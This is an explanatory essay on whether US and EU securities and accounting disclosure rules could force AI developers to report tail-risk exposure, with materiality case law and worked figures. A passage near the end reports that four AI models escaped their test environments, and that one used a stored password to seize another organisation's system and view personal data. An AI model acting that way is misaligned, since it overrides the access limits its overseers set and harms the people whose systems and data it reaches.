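# Could financial disclosure rules force AI companies to report tail-risk exposure?

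## What companies must tell investors, and the case for using it on AI

Securities disclosure rules require companies that sell shares to the public to publish facts about their business, their accounts and the risks to both. In the United States, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) writes and enforces these rules. A company files a prospectus (Form S-1) before it first sells shares, then an annual report (Form 10-K) every year and a shorter report each quarter. Several developers of advanced AI now file these documents, and two of them, Anthropic and SpaceX, went public only in 2026. Their listings raise the question of whether disclosure rules could reveal the tail risk of AI, meaning a loss that is very unlikely in any one year but very large if it happens.

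Disclosure rules exist because people who sell shares know far more about the company than people who buy them. In the Securities Act of 1933 and the Securities Exchange Act of 1934, Congress required sellers to disclose what they know and left buyers to judge it. The SEC does not decide whether an investment is wise. The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) carries the standard notice that no regulator has approved the shares or vouched for the document, and that claiming otherwise is a crime. Much of the pressure to be accurate comes from private lawsuits. Investors who lose money can sue over a false statement or omission if it was material, meaning important enough that a reasonable investor would want to know about it.

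The disclosures are therefore meant for investors. Paul Atkins, the SEC's chair, said in February 2026 that the system's original intent was "protect[ing] the public with the least possible interference with honest business", according to Thomson Reuters' *SEC Chairman Atkins Offers Details on Planned Disclosure Rule Reforms* (2026). People worried about AI can read the filings for free, but companies only have to disclose what investors need.

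### Where each kind of information goes

A company could disclose AI risk in five parts of a filing. Regulation S-K, the SEC's rules on what companies must describe in words, covers four of them in its numbered Items. Accounting standards cover the fifth, the notes to the financial statements.

Item 101, reproduced in Deloitte's *Subpart 229.100 — Business*, governs the business description. A company describes its products and sources of revenue, the state of its development work, its competitors, and the effect that complying with regulation may have on its spending, earnings and competitive position. The SEC's *Modernization of Regulation S–K Items 101, 103, and 105* (2020) extended the compliance topic from environmental law to all material government regulation, so a developer that expects a safety law to raise its costs materially would say so in this section.

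Companies usually discuss catastrophe in the risk factors section of their filings. Under Item 105, a company discusses the material factors that make an investment "speculative or risky" and explains how each one affects the company or its shares. Generic risks go last, under their own heading, and a company whose discussion runs past 15 pages must add a summary of at most two pages. Ortutay (2026), in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, counted 93 pages of risk factors in Anthropic's 335-page filing. A company can satisfy Item 105 without giving a probability or a dollar amount, and it has to discuss harm to other people only as a cause of harm to the investment.

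Item 103 requires a company to describe any material case pending against it, including the court, the date, the main parties, the alleged facts and the relief sought. It must do the same for cases it knows a government authority is contemplating. It may leave out a claim for damages worth no more than 10 percent of its current assets (cash and whatever it expects to turn into cash within a year), though it must add together cases that raise largely the same issues. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) put Anthropic's money on hand at $131 billion. If its current assets are about the same, Anthropic could leave a damages claim of up to roughly $13 billion out of the legal proceedings section, although it might still have to mention the claim elsewhere in the filing.

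The threshold for disclosing pollution cases is much lower. If a government is a party and could impose a penalty, the company must describe the case unless it reasonably expects to pay less than $300,000. The company may choose a different threshold, up to $1 million or 1 percent of its current assets, whichever is less. AI safety cases have no special threshold. Advocates of an AI rule can cite the pollution rule as a precedent, because it shows that the SEC has already singled out one class of public harm for closer reporting.

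Item 303 covers management's discussion and analysis, where executives explain the company's results and what may change them. Deloitte's *Management's Discussion and Analysis of Financial Condition and Results of Operations (MD&A)* explains that executives must disclose any trend, event or uncertainty they know of that is "reasonably likely" to change the company's future finances materially. The SEC's 2003 *Commission Guidance Regarding Management's Discussion and Analysis* also emphasizes what management already knows. At an AI developer, the obvious candidate for disclosure is the cost of computing power, and Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's commitments at roughly $800 billion. It is much less obvious that a disaster with no precedent can count as a "known" uncertainty.

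The notes to the accounts explain the figures on the balance sheet and, unlike the risk factors, are examined by outside auditors. According to edgar.tools, a data service for company filings, the note on commitments and contingencies lists purchase commitments, guarantees, pending litigation and regulatory proceedings, including possible payments that do not yet appear as liabilities. The company leaves out a potential loss, describes it or records it as a cost, depending on how likely it is.

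### Which AI developers file

Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, is the newest to file. Anthropic (2026) announced on June 1 that it had confidentially submitted a draft prospectus, which lets SEC staff review the text before investors see it. The public version followed on October 26. According to Financer's *Anthropic IPO* (2026), the registration took effect on November 18, and trading began the next day after a sale of 980 million shares at $83 each, about $81 billion in all. Anthropic has not yet filed its first annual report.

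SpaceX belongs on the list because it owns xAI, which develops the Grok models, as Axios noted in *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch*. AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* (2026) dates SpaceX's final prospectus to June 12, 2026, and reports that the offering raised $75 billion before any extra shares. Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta have filed annual reports for many years. Their filings cover AI alongside advertising, software and cloud computing, so a loss that would ruin a specialist AI developer might look smaller beside the rest of the business.

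As of early December 2026, OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, does not yet file publicly, so the investing public cannot read its prospectus. Wehner reported in June that the company had submitted a confidential S-1 but had not decided when to list (*OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages*, 2026). In September its chief executive, Sam Altman, ruled out a 2026 listing, saying the moment would be ill-advised "given everything happening with safety" (Garfinkle, *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s IPO window has been pushed to 2027*, 2026). The company now expects to list in the first half of 2027, according to EconoTimes (*OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues*, 2026).

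Whether a company must file disclosures depends on its shares, not its technology. A private developer can train a model as powerful and dangerous as a listed rival's without publishing any risk factors. Investors' filings sometimes include information about private companies. Before Anthropic listed, Amazon's quarterly report recorded a $50.5 billion rise in the value of its Anthropic stock, as AllMind notes. Readers could learn from this what a shareholder thought Anthropic was worth, but very little about what could go wrong inside the company.

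### Three meanings of "tail risk"

People use "AI tail risk" to mean existing claims, catastrophe liability or external harm. Disclosure rules apply differently to each, and treating them as the same thing causes much confusion.

An existing claim is one that somebody has already made against the company, so the event has happened and only the amount owed is uncertain. Copyright is the main example at Anthropic. Authors sued the company in the Bartz case over its use of their books, and it made a first settlement payment of $450 million on August 19, 2026, with a second due by September 25, 2027, according to AllMind. *Anthropic’s IPO S1 defends fair use in acquiring & using training data* (ChatGPTIsEatingtheWorld, 2026) notes that the prospectus still flags copyright liability on a novel legal issue. Existing claims can also carry tail risk. US law allows damages of up to $150,000 for each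 work that a defendant wilfully copies, so a suit over 100,000 books could in theory reach $15 billion.

Catastrophe liability is what courts might make a company pay if a disaster happened. Anthropic wrote in its prospectus that its most capable models have shown abilities that could give "meaningful assistance to malicious actors" who want chemical or biological weapons (ABC News, *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk*, 2026). If someone used such help to release a pathogen, the families of the dead could sue the developer for negligence. Today there is no claimant or lawsuit, and the company has no past case from which to estimate the damages. Lost customers and emergency regulation after the same disaster would also cost the company money, even without a lawsuit, and are just as hard to report in advance.

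External harm is the part of a harm that falls on others and never becomes a cost to the company. The extreme example is an AI system that escapes human control and causes human extinction, which would leave nobody to sue or own shares. Anthropic's prospectus mentions "existential risks to humanity", but financial accounts don't record a loss of that kind.

In a smaller disaster, the company would bear part of the harm and everyone else would bear the rest. If a pathogen killed a million people, and each death were valued at $10 million, a round figure somewhat below what US agencies use when they weigh safety rules, the harm would be $10 trillion. A developer with $131 billion in cash could pay about 1.3 percent of that. It could raise more by selling assets or shares, but the disaster would have cut the price of both, and shareholders can lose no more than they put in. Whatever the company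 paid would be its exposure, the part of the harm that falls on the company. The rest, probably nearly all of it, would be external harm.

### The argument in five premises

An advocate must establish five things to show that securities disclosure could reveal AI tail risk and that revealing it would help.

1. A catastrophe would cost the company money. Victims would sue, customers would leave and governments would step in. The costs could even reach a developer whose own models did nothing wrong, since Anthropic told investors that a serious incident "involving any frontier AI" could bring a public backlash and sweeping regulation on the whole industry, as Ortutay reported. The open question is how much of the harm would come back to the company and how much would stay external.

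2. That possible cost is material. The trouble here is that a tail risk joins a tiny probability to a huge sum. A one-in-a-thousand chance each year of losing $100 billion averages out at $100 million a year, less than a tenth of one percent of Anthropic's money on hand. The loss itself, if it came, would take about three quarters of that money. A reasonable investor could care about either number.

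3. A rule can compel the company to report it. Item 103 depends on cases that are pending or that a government is known to be contemplating, and Item 303 on trends and uncertainties that management already knows about, so an advocate may need a new rule, perhaps one modelled on climate disclosure. The SEC is moving the other way. Atkins (2026), in *Statement by Chair Atkins on Reforming Regulation S-K*, invited comments until April 13 on how to revise the regulation so as to "avoid compelling the disclosure of immaterial information". A rule for public companies would also miss any developer that stays private.

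4. The report would be informative. Opinions of Anthropic's prospectus already differ on this. Brian Mulberry of Zacks Investment Research, speaking to Ortutay, praised the US market for making companies outline their risks clearly. Mowshowitz, who went through the text closely, called such filings mostly "repetitious boilerplate" and found existential risk mentioned only briefly. A sentence telling investors that disaster is possible adds little to what they have read in the newspapers. An estimate of how likely the company thinks it is, or what it would cost, could add a great deal, provided that the estimate was any good.

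5. Informed investors would change what the company does. They can refuse to buy, insist on a lower price or vote against directors. OpenAI recently cut its fundraising target from $30 billion to no more than $20 billion because investor interest fell short, as EconoTimes reported, so investors can clearly alter a developer's plans, although the article does not link their reluctance to safety. Votes count for less at Anthropic. A company that its founders own will hold 50.1 percent of the votes on general matters, and a separate trust, whose trustees have no financial stake, has the power to elect most of the board. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, which means that its directors must balance shareholders' profits against the interests of the people its conduct affects. That could lead the board to act on safety without any push from investors, or to resist investors who wanted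 less of it.

The argument works only if all five premises are true, which can depend on the kind of tail risk. The following sections test each premise in turn for existing claims, catastrophe liability and external harm.

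## Materiality: when an unlikely loss must be reported

A company has to report a risk only if it is material, so courts need a way to decide when an unlikely event is material. US courts have developed one mostly in four cases, about a takeover, a copper discovery, a merger and a cold remedy. None involved a catastrophe, so applying them to AI takes some argument by analogy.

### The reasonable investor

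The basic definition of materiality comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *TSC Industries, Inc. v. Northway, Inc.* (1976). National Industries had bought 34 percent of TSC from the founder's family and then proposed to buy the rest with its own securities. Northway, a TSC shareholder, sued, arguing that the proxy statement, the document shareholders receive before a vote, hid how far National already controlled TSC and made the price look better than it was.

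The appeals court had treated as material any fact that a reasonable shareholder "might" consider important. The Supreme Court thought this bar too low, because companies afraid of lawsuits would "bury the shareholders in an avalanche of trivial information" without making them better informed. It required a "substantial likelihood" that a reasonable shareholder would consider the fact important in deciding how to vote. This means the shareholder would likely have seen the fact as having "significantly altered the 'total mix' of information made available". Nobody has to prove that the shareholder would have voted differently. John White, a former head of the SEC division that reviews company filings, described the test in March 2024 as a "would" standard and not a "could" standard, according to Thomson Reuters' *No Need to Change SEC Guidance on Materiality*.

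The Court decided part of the TSC case by looking at the "total mix" of information. The proxy statement had already disclosed that National owned 34 percent of TSC and had nominated five of its ten directors. Given this, the Court could not say that the senior posts two of those nominees held on the TSC board were so obviously important that a judge should rule on them without a trial. By the same reasoning, an AI company adds very little to the mix by repeating the familiar warning of disaster, but it could add a lot by disclosing an unpublished test in which its own model helped somebody design a pathogen.

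### Balancing probability against magnitude

For uncertain events, courts use a method older than TSC. It comes from *SEC v. Texas Gulf Sulphur Co.* (1968), decided by the Second Circuit, a federal appeals court in New York. In November 1963 the company drilled a test hole near Timmins, Ontario, and its chief geologist estimated by eye that the core held 1.15 percent copper and 8.64 percent zinc over 599 feet. None of the company's expert witnesses had heard of a comparable first hole. The company concealed the hole while it bought the surrounding land. During that time, several people who knew about the core, and others they were said to have tipped off, increased their combined holdings from 1,135 shares to 8,235 and bought options on another 12,300.

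The defendants' experts said one core does not prove there is a mine, and the trial judge agreed that the result was too "remote" to be material. The Second Circuit reversed, holding that materiality depends on balancing the "indicated probability that the event will occur" against its "anticipated magnitude" for the company as a whole. The possibility of a vast mine was "more than marginal", which was enough to make it material. The shares closed at about $17 when drilling began and sold for about $58 six months later.

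The judges gave great weight to the insiders' own trading, which they called the only truly objective evidence that the core mattered. A plaintiff suing an AI developer could look for similar evidence, such as executives selling shares after a bad safety test. The judges also counted speculators as reasonable investors, so a company cannot defend an omission by saying that only speculators would have cared. They required insiders to disclose basic facts before trading, but not their "educated guesses or predictions". On this reasoning, an executive who wanted to sell after an alarming test would have to wait until the company had published the result, but the company would not have to publish anyone's estimate of the odds of disaster.

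Twenty years later the U.S. Supreme Court adopted the balance in *Basic v. Levinson* (1988). Basic made heat-resistant materials for the steel industry. In 1977 and 1978 it publicly denied three times that it was negotiating a merger, although its officers had been talking to Combustion Engineering since 1976. In December 1978 its board accepted an offer of $46 a share, and shareholders who had sold after the first denial sued.

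Basic wanted a clear rule that merger talks become material only when the two sides agree on price and structure. The U.S. Supreme Court refused, reasoning that a rule treating any single fact as always decisive would cover too much or too little. It told courts to look for signs of probability, such as board resolutions, instructions to investment bankers and actual negotiations, and signs of magnitude, such as the size of the two companies. In a footnote, the Court quoted an advisory committee's view that materiality cannot be reduced to "a numerical formula". Another footnote noted that the ruling did not address other kinds of "contingent or speculative information", such as earnings forecasts. Merger talks produce documents that help a judge estimate how likely a deal is. There is much less evidence for a disaster that has never happened, perhaps only board minutes and internal tests,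 so weighing probability against magnitude is hardest for the kinds of AI disasters that worry people.

In 2011 the Court also rejected a statistical cut-off for materiality. Matrixx Initiatives, which sold a cold remedy called Zicam, had received reports that users had lost their sense of smell. The company argued that such reports are not material until there are enough of them to show a statistically significant risk. All nine justices disagreed, according to SCOTUSblog's *Matrixx Initiatives, Inc. v. Siracusano*. The ABA Journal's *Investor Suit over Disclosure of Zicam Side Effects Gets Green Light* quotes Justice Sonia Sotomayor as writing that materiality "cannot be reduced to a bright-line rule". The National Law Review's *United States Supreme Court Reiterates Materiality Standard* reports that the justices thought a statistical cut-off would "artificially" exclude information that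 a reasonable investor would consider significant.

An AI developer therefore cannot dismiss three dangerous incidents just because three is a small number. Matrixx's shareholders, however, alleged that the company had information that "plausibly indicated a reliable causal link" between Zicam and the loss of smell, which threatened its leading product, according to The D&O Diary's *Supreme Court Rejects Statistical Significance Requirement for Securities Suit Materiality* (2011). No comparable incident reports support the argument that future models might escape control. A company may lawfully omit even a fact that passes all these tests if no rule requires disclosing it and the omission does not make another statement misleading.

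### The 5 percent habit

Accountants have a 5 percent rule of thumb for materiality, but it comes from judging errors in the accounts rather than unlikely losses. Many companies and auditors treat an error as immaterial if it changes the relevant item, usually earnings, by less than 5 percent. The SEC's *Staff Accounting Bulletin No. 99* (1999) deals with a company that has overstated its net income by 4 percent and wants to leave the error alone. SEC staff accepted 5 percent as a first step in the analysis but wrote that relying on it exclusively "has no basis in the accounting literature or the law".

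The staff listed circumstances that can make a small error material. The error might turn a loss into a profit, hide a failure to meet analysts' forecasts, put the company in breach of a loan agreement, raise managers' bonuses or conceal an unlawful transaction. A known pattern of sharp share price reactions can also be a factor. The bulletin explains how SEC staff apply the law and is not a rule, but it is based on the TSC definition.

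Companies also depart from the 5 percent benchmark in the other direction. Acito, Burks and Johnson, in *The Materiality of Accounting Errors*, read companies' correspondence with the SEC about mistakes in their accounts. In most of the cases they reviewed, managers called the error immaterial even though it exceeded 5 percent of earnings, often by a wide margin and in more than one period. The managers usually admitted this and argued that the benchmark did not suit their case.

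Two footnotes in the bulletin bear on tail risk. One quotes an accounting standard under which larger errors may be acceptable in items that are harder to estimate, such as possible liabilities from lawsuits. That would favour a company with only a rough idea of its AI liability. In the other, the staff said they were not addressing whether events may matter to investors "for non-financial reasons", a question that becomes important when the risk is extinction.

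### Why management's discussion follows a different test

When the SEC revised Item 303, the rule for management's discussion and analysis, it rejected one commenter's proposal to adopt the Basic balance. The SEC explained in *Management's Discussion and Analysis, Selected Financial Data, and Supplementary Financial Information* (2021) that the balance could make companies disclose matters that are "large in potential magnitude but low in probability", which is close to a definition of tail risk. It added that courts had developed the balance for mergers, where people can readily estimate the probability, timing and effects.

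Under the "reasonably likely" test, management considers whether a trend, event or uncertainty it already knows about is likely to occur. If it is, and it would be reasonably likely to have a material effect on the company's finances, the company must disclose it. The company may leave out a remote event, however large its effect would be. The SEC set no percentage at which an event stops being remote, but management's judgement must be objectively reasonable.

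The SEC placed a category between these two outcomes that could matter for AI. It covers events that are not remote and events whose likelihood management cannot assess. A company should disclose such an event if it would be reasonably likely to have a material effect if it happened, and if a reasonable investor would think that leaving it out significantly altered the mix of information. A developer that puts its yearly chance of a catastrophe at 0.1 percent therefore has a good argument for not disclosing it, since most people would call that remote. A developer that admits it cannot estimate the chance may have to disclose, so the rule gives companies some reason to prefer a confident low number to admitting ignorance.

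A company could reply that it does not "know" of any such uncertainty in Item 303's sense, and that the SEC did not want "unnecessarily speculative information". This reply is convincing for a developer that is aware only of the public debate, but much weaker for one whose own tests have found dangerous abilities in a model it sells.

### A 0.1 percent chance of losing $350 billion

If an AI developer worth $1.75 trillion faces a 0.1 percent chance each year of losing a fifth of its value, the possible loss is $350 billion. The expected loss, which is the loss multiplied by its probability, is $350 million a year, or 0.02 percent of the company's value.

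| Yearly chance of losing $350 billion | Expected loss per year | Share of company's value |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $350 million | 0.02% |
| 1% | $3.5 billion | 0.2% |
| 5% | $17.5 billion | 1% |
| 25% | $87.5 billion | 5% |

If a court applied the accountants' 5 percent benchmark to the company's value, the risk would become material only at a 25 percent chance each year. That threshold would be too high to serve as a warning, because hardly anyone would hold shares in a company with a one-in-four chance every year of losing $350 billion.

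The threshold also depends on whether the expected loss is compared with market value or earnings. The 5 percent rule of thumb usually applies to earnings. If the developer earned $20 billion a year, 5 percent would be $1 billion, and a yearly chance of just under 0.3 percent would produce an expected loss of that size. Both measures are reasonable, but the thresholds they give in this example differ by a factor of nearly ninety. If the developer made no profit, the earnings calculation would give no threshold.

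Lawyers could argue the example either way under Basic, because the Court told judges to balance probability and magnitude but neither told them to multiply the two nor named a figure at which the result becomes material.

One reason to call the risk material is that the loss would be more than two and a half times Anthropic's money on hand. Another is that the chance of it recurs every year. If investors discount the company's future profits at 8 percent a year and expect no growth, a permanent expected loss of 0.02 percent a year lowers the value of the shares by about 0.25 percent, or $4.4 billion. If they expect profits to grow at 5 percent a year, the reduction is about 0.7 percent, or $11.6 billion.

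Investors may also care about more than the average loss. They can protect themselves against a factory fire by owning shares in many companies, since the factories will not all burn at once. But an AI disaster that cost one developer a fifth of its value would probably hurt its rivals, their chip suppliers and the cloud companies in the same week. Investors normally demand extra return for losses that hit many companies at once, so they would mark the shares down by more than the expected loss.

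On the other side, two cents on a $100 share is far less than the price moves in an ordinary hour of trading. A large company also faces many thousand-to-one disasters, including earthquakes, wars and the sudden death of its chief executive, and a filing that described them all would be the avalanche of information that the Court feared in TSC. The 0.1 percent is a guess, and the true figure might be ten times higher or lower. The judges in Texas Gulf Sulphur relied on a possibility that was "more than marginal", but they had a drill core as evidence. Investors who follow AI news have also already allowed for some risk of this kind.

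The case against disclosure seems stronger for the 0.1 percent figure alone, but the case for it is stronger when the company learns something that would change the figure. If a test raised the yearly chance from 0.1 percent to 2 percent, the expected loss would rise from $350 million to $7 billion a year. That is still only 0.4 percent of the company's value, but discounted at 8 percent with no growth, as before, the increase would lower the share price by nearly 5 percent. A reasonable investor would very likely want to know about it.

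A company cannot count on a ruling before trial that its silence was lawful. Under TSC, a judge may decide materiality without a trial only if reasonable minds could not differ, and in this example they plainly could. A one-sentence warning has almost no downside, so a cautious lawyer will usually add one. The lawyer has more reason to leave out any numerical estimate behind the warning, because publishing it would give plaintiffs a standard to judge the company against.

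### Human extinction

Now suppose the 0.1 percent chance is of human extinction. Shareholders would lose the company's full value of $1.75 trillion but no more, so the expected loss is $1.75 billion a year, or 0.1 percent of that value. This is only five times the expected loss in the previous example, although extinction would be a far worse disaster.

At $10 million per life, the round figure from the pathogen example, the deaths of about 8 billion people amount to a harm of $80 quadrillion. The shareholders' loss is about 1/46,000 of that. The $80 quadrillion also leaves out everyone who would have been born later, and many philosophers think this is most of what extinction would destroy. A materiality test based on the investor caps the harm it counts at the share price, although the full harm has no obvious upper limit.

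An investor choosing between shares has even less reason to weigh extinction than this figure suggests. Extinction would destroy the value of every share, bond and bank deposit together, so its probability gives nobody a financial reason to prefer one investment to another, though it might persuade some people to save less and spend more. A $350 billion lawsuit against one developer can matter more to the investor's choice, because it is a reason to buy another company's shares.

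This holds even for someone who thinks extinction fairly likely. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026), mostly a parody of the risk factors an AI company might write, mentions an Anthropic researcher who put the odds of human extinction from AI above 10 percent. For a company worth $1.75 trillion, those odds imply an expected loss of more than $175 billion over whatever period the researcher had in mind, well over 5 percent of the company's value. But an investor who agreed with the researcher would still have nowhere safer to put the money.

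The wording of the TSC test does not limit importance to money, and a shareholder deciding how to vote on a company's directors might well care more about survival than about profit. The SEC staff left this possibility open when they set non-financial reasons aside in 1999, but the current SEC is unlikely to take it up. Jones Day's *SEC Outlines 2026 Disclosure Reform Priorities* (2026) reports that Atkins and James Moloney, who runs the division that reviews filings, both argued in February for disclosure rules grounded in "financial materiality". Atkins had already turned down a preliminary proposal from the SEC's Investor Advisory Committee to have companies define AI, report how they use it and explain how their boards oversee it, according to Bloomberg Law's *SEC Chairman Atkins Spurns AI Reporting Push for Companies* (2025). He said that companies must already report such things if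 they are material.

Extinction risk can still require disclosure indirectly, because fear of a catastrophe could cost the company money long before one occurred, for instance if key researchers resigned. A developer can therefore have a duty to tell investors that people are afraid of its products without having to say whether the fear is justified.

### Double materiality in the European Union

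The European Union's Corporate Sustainability Reporting Directive of 2022 requires a company to report on a sustainability matter if it passes either of two tests, an approach called double materiality. Financial materiality covers how the matter could affect the company's finances, much as in the United States. Impact materiality covers the company's own effects on people and the environment, even if they never cost the company anything. US rules largely leave out this kind of external harm.

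Under the European Sustainability Reporting Standards of 2023, which put the directive into practice, a company judges a possible harm by its likelihood and its severity. Severity depends on how grave the harm would be, how widely it would spread and how hard it would be to put right. For a possible harm to human rights, severity takes precedence over likelihood. Human extinction would score the maximum on all three parts of severity, and the limit on what shareholders can lose would not reduce that score. The SEC, by contrast, chose its test for Item 303 partly to keep improbable disasters out.

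Even so, a European report might not contain an estimate of catastrophic AI risk. The company does the assessment itself, and a developer that judged the chance negligible could say so or leave the subject out. The standards cover topics such as pollution, working conditions and consumer safety but have no chapter on dangerous technology, so a developer that reported the risk would have to describe it under one of those headings or as a disclosure specific to its own business. It could do so in words, without giving a probability or a cost.

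The EU has also cut the number of companies that must report. The European Commission proposed the changes in February 2025 in a package known as the Omnibus, and in April the EU delayed reporting by two years for companies that had not yet begun. The final directive, adopted in February 2026, covers only companies with more than 1,000 employees and more than €450 million in annual turnover. These limits exclude more than four-fifths of the roughly 50,000 companies that the Commission had expected to report under the original law.

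The EU kept double materiality when it made the cuts, but it dropped its plan for separate industry standards, which would have been a natural place for rules about AI developers. In December 2025, EFRAG, the body that drafts the standards, proposed a shorter set that has about 60 percent fewer mandatory data points and keeps both tests.

The directive's most important feature for AI may be that it also covers companies without a stock market listing. From the 2028 financial year, a non-European group must report if it has more than €450 million in annual turnover within the EU and a large enough subsidiary or branch there. OpenAI could therefore have to report even if it never went public. Reports by non-European groups concentrate on impacts and need not describe the risks to the company itself, so a US developer could end up describing the harm it might do to others in its European report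 and the risks to its investors only in its US disclosures.

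## Loss contingencies: what reaches the financial statements

Even a material risk may never appear in a company's audited accounts. US accounting rules require a company to report a possible loss there only if it comes from a situation that already exists, and the AI disasters that worry people most have not happened.

The main rule is ASC 450-20, which the Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB) first issued in 1975. FASB is a private body whose standards the SEC requires public companies to follow. Auditors check the accounts, so an AI liability that appeared there would be more credible than a warning in the risk factors.

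### How the rule works

A company works through three questions in order.

1. Is there an existing situation? FASB's definition, which Deloitte's *History of Guidance on Contingencies* reproduces, covers an "existing condition, situation, or set of circumstances" that may lead to a loss, depending on future events. A pending lawsuit counts, and so does a defect in a product that customers already own. "General or unspecified business risks", such as the chance of a recession, do not count, and the company need not mention them in the accounts.

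2. How likely is the loss? The definitions in the PCAOB's *AU Section 337B*, a page of the US audit regulator, are loose. A loss is probable if the events that would confirm it are likely, remote if the chance of them is slight, and reasonably possible if it falls in between. FASB attached no percentages. Accountants often treat about 75 percent as probable and anything below about 10 percent as remote.

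3. Can the company estimate the amount? If the loss is probable and the company can estimate it, the company accrues it, which means subtracting it from profit now and showing it as a liability. If the estimate is a range, the company records the best figure in it. If no figure is better than the others, it records the lowest.

The accounting firm KPMG reduces the answers to three outcomes: record the loss and describe it, describe it only, or do neither.

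| Likelihood | The company can estimate the loss | The company cannot estimate it |
|---|---|---|
| Probable | Accrue it, and describe any further loss that is reasonably possible | Describe it |
| Reasonably possible | Describe it and give the estimate or range | Describe it and state that no estimate is possible |
| Remote | Usually leave it out | Usually leave it out |

Suppose a company expects to lose a lawsuit and thinks the damages will be between $100 million and $500 million, with every figure equally likely. It accrues $100 million and discloses a possible further loss of up to $400 million. The expected loss is $300 million, three times the liability on the balance sheet. The gap grows as the range of possible damages widens.

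The likelihood bands measure the chance that something in the past will turn out to have cost the company money, not the chance of an accident next year.

If harm has already happened but nobody has complained, the company does not have to disclose it unless a claim is probable and there is at least a reasonable possibility of losing it. FASB's examples of events that tend to produce claims are an accident or catastrophe and a government investigation that is likely to end in enforcement, because private lawsuits often follow.

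### Anthropic's copyright settlement

The Bartz case passed through most of these stages in about a year. Three authors sued Anthropic in August 2024 over its use of pirated books. Anthropic argued that its copying was fair use, a serious defense because courts had not settled how copyright applies to training AI models. At that stage a loss was at least reasonably possible, so the rule called for a description.

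In June 2025 Judge William Alsup ruled that Anthropic had made fair use of books in training Claude but not in building a library from pirated copies. In July he let the plaintiffs sue on behalf of a class of copyright owners. A loss now looked probable, but its size was very hard to estimate. Statutory damages normally start at $750 a work and rise to $150,000 for wilful copying. The final class covered 482,460 works, according to Silicon Canals, so damages on those works alone could have ranged from $362 million to $72 billion. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reaches $1.5 Billion Author Copyright Settlement* put the worst case at trial as high as $1 trillion, more than five times what the company was worth at the time. If Anthropic had considered no figure between $362 million and $72 billion a better estimate than any other, it would have accrued $362 million.

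The two sides reached a deal in late August, as Publishers Weekly (2025) reported. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 a book. That amount became its best estimate of the loss, so the rule required it to accrue the whole sum, even though it is paying in four instalments. It paid the first $300 million in October 2025, and the last instalment is due in September 2027. A company may have to accrue a loss even before it has a deal. Deloitte's *Contingencies, Loss Recoveries, and Guarantees* describes the presumption that an offer to settle indicates a loss to accrue as "extremely difficult to overcome", even if the company withdraws the offer before it issues its accounts.

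Anthropic was private in 2025, so the public could not read its accounts, but investors could find the settlement in the accounts of a company that stood to receive money from it. Cape Fear Advisors pointed out in *Anthropic, Adding It Up* that News Corp mentioned the settlement in a quarterly report because its subsidiary HarperCollins belongs to the class. News Corp described the timing and amount of any proceeds as uncertain.

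Anthropic is still exposed to losses after the settlement. Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026) reports that about 100 authors and publishers who opted out have filed their own suits, and that a class member has appealed. Anthropic therefore has to consider whether a loss beyond the $1.5 billion is reasonably possible. If those who opted out owned 1,000 of the books between them, they could win at most $150 million in statutory damages, which is small for a company with $131 billion on hand.

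### The international rule

Most large economies outside the United States use international accounting standards, in which IAS 37 covers loss contingencies, as ASC 450-20 does in US standards. This matters for AI because some developers are listed outside the United States. MiniMax, a Chinese developer, went public in Hong Kong in January 2026, and Disney and other Hollywood studios are suing it for copyright infringement.

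IAS 37 sets a lower bar for recording a loss than the US rule because it defines "probable" as more likely than not. If a company thought it had a 60 percent chance of losing a $1 billion case, it would record the $1 billion under IAS 37 but would probably only describe the case under the US rule. When every figure in a range is equally likely, a company using IAS 37 records the midpoint. For the 482,460 books, the midpoint is $36.4 billion, about a hundred times the $362 million that the US rule would produce. No company would think a $72 billion verdict as likely as a $1.5 billion one, so the actual gap would have been smaller, but the example shows that a published liability can depend more on the accounting rule than on the facts of the case.

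In "extremely rare cases", IAS 37 also lets a company withhold details that would seriously prejudice its position in a dispute. The company must still disclose the general nature of the dispute, that it has left something out, and why. The US rule has no such exemption, but a US company can often get a similar result by stating that it cannot estimate the loss.

Neither rule covers a disaster that might happen later. A company records a liability under IAS 37 only if it has a present obligation from a past event.

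### Claims and investigations still open

In January 2026 a group of music publishers sued Anthropic for more than $3 billion over some 20,000 songs, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic confidentially files for IPO*. The claim is roughly the statutory maximum of $150,000 per song. Item 103 would let Anthropic leave a claim of up to about $13 billion out of its legal proceedings section, and this one is well below that. The notes to the accounts have no such threshold. If a loss is reasonably possible and would be material, Anthropic must describe the case there and either estimate the loss or state that it cannot.

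The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, sent Anthropic a civil investigative demand in October 2026. *Anthropic IPO filing flags legal risks as Claude advisor offering expands* (Almazora, 2026) describes it as a compulsory request, much like a subpoena, for material on consumer protection, privacy, data protection and product safety. The FTC has not accused the company of anything, so the accounting rule treats this as a claim that nobody has made yet. Anthropic would have to describe it in the notes to its financial statements only if it thought a claim probable and a bad outcome reasonably possible. Anthropic disclosed the demand in its prospectus, so investors may have learned of it earlier than they would have under the accounting rule alone.

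Almazora also reports that four Anthropic models broke out of their test environments and reached real computer systems, after an error left the tests connected to the internet. One of them used a stored password to take control of another organisation's system and viewed one person's personal data. Anthropic notified everyone affected. These events have already happened, so a possible claim over them passes the first question in the procedure. However, any damages would probably be far too small to be material, and the rule does not apply to immaterial items, so the accounts can omit the escapes.

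The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who killed himself after months of conversations with ChatGPT, sued OpenAI in August 2025. Seven more suits against the company followed that November, four of them over suicides. In December, the estate of a Connecticut woman killed by her son sued both OpenAI and Microsoft. In a message posted on November 16, 2026, and reproduced in DMNews' *Anthropic's prospectus warns of “existential risks to humanity”* (2026), Senator Bernie Sanders wrote that California is suing OpenAI for "knowingly building artificial intelligence models without safeguards".

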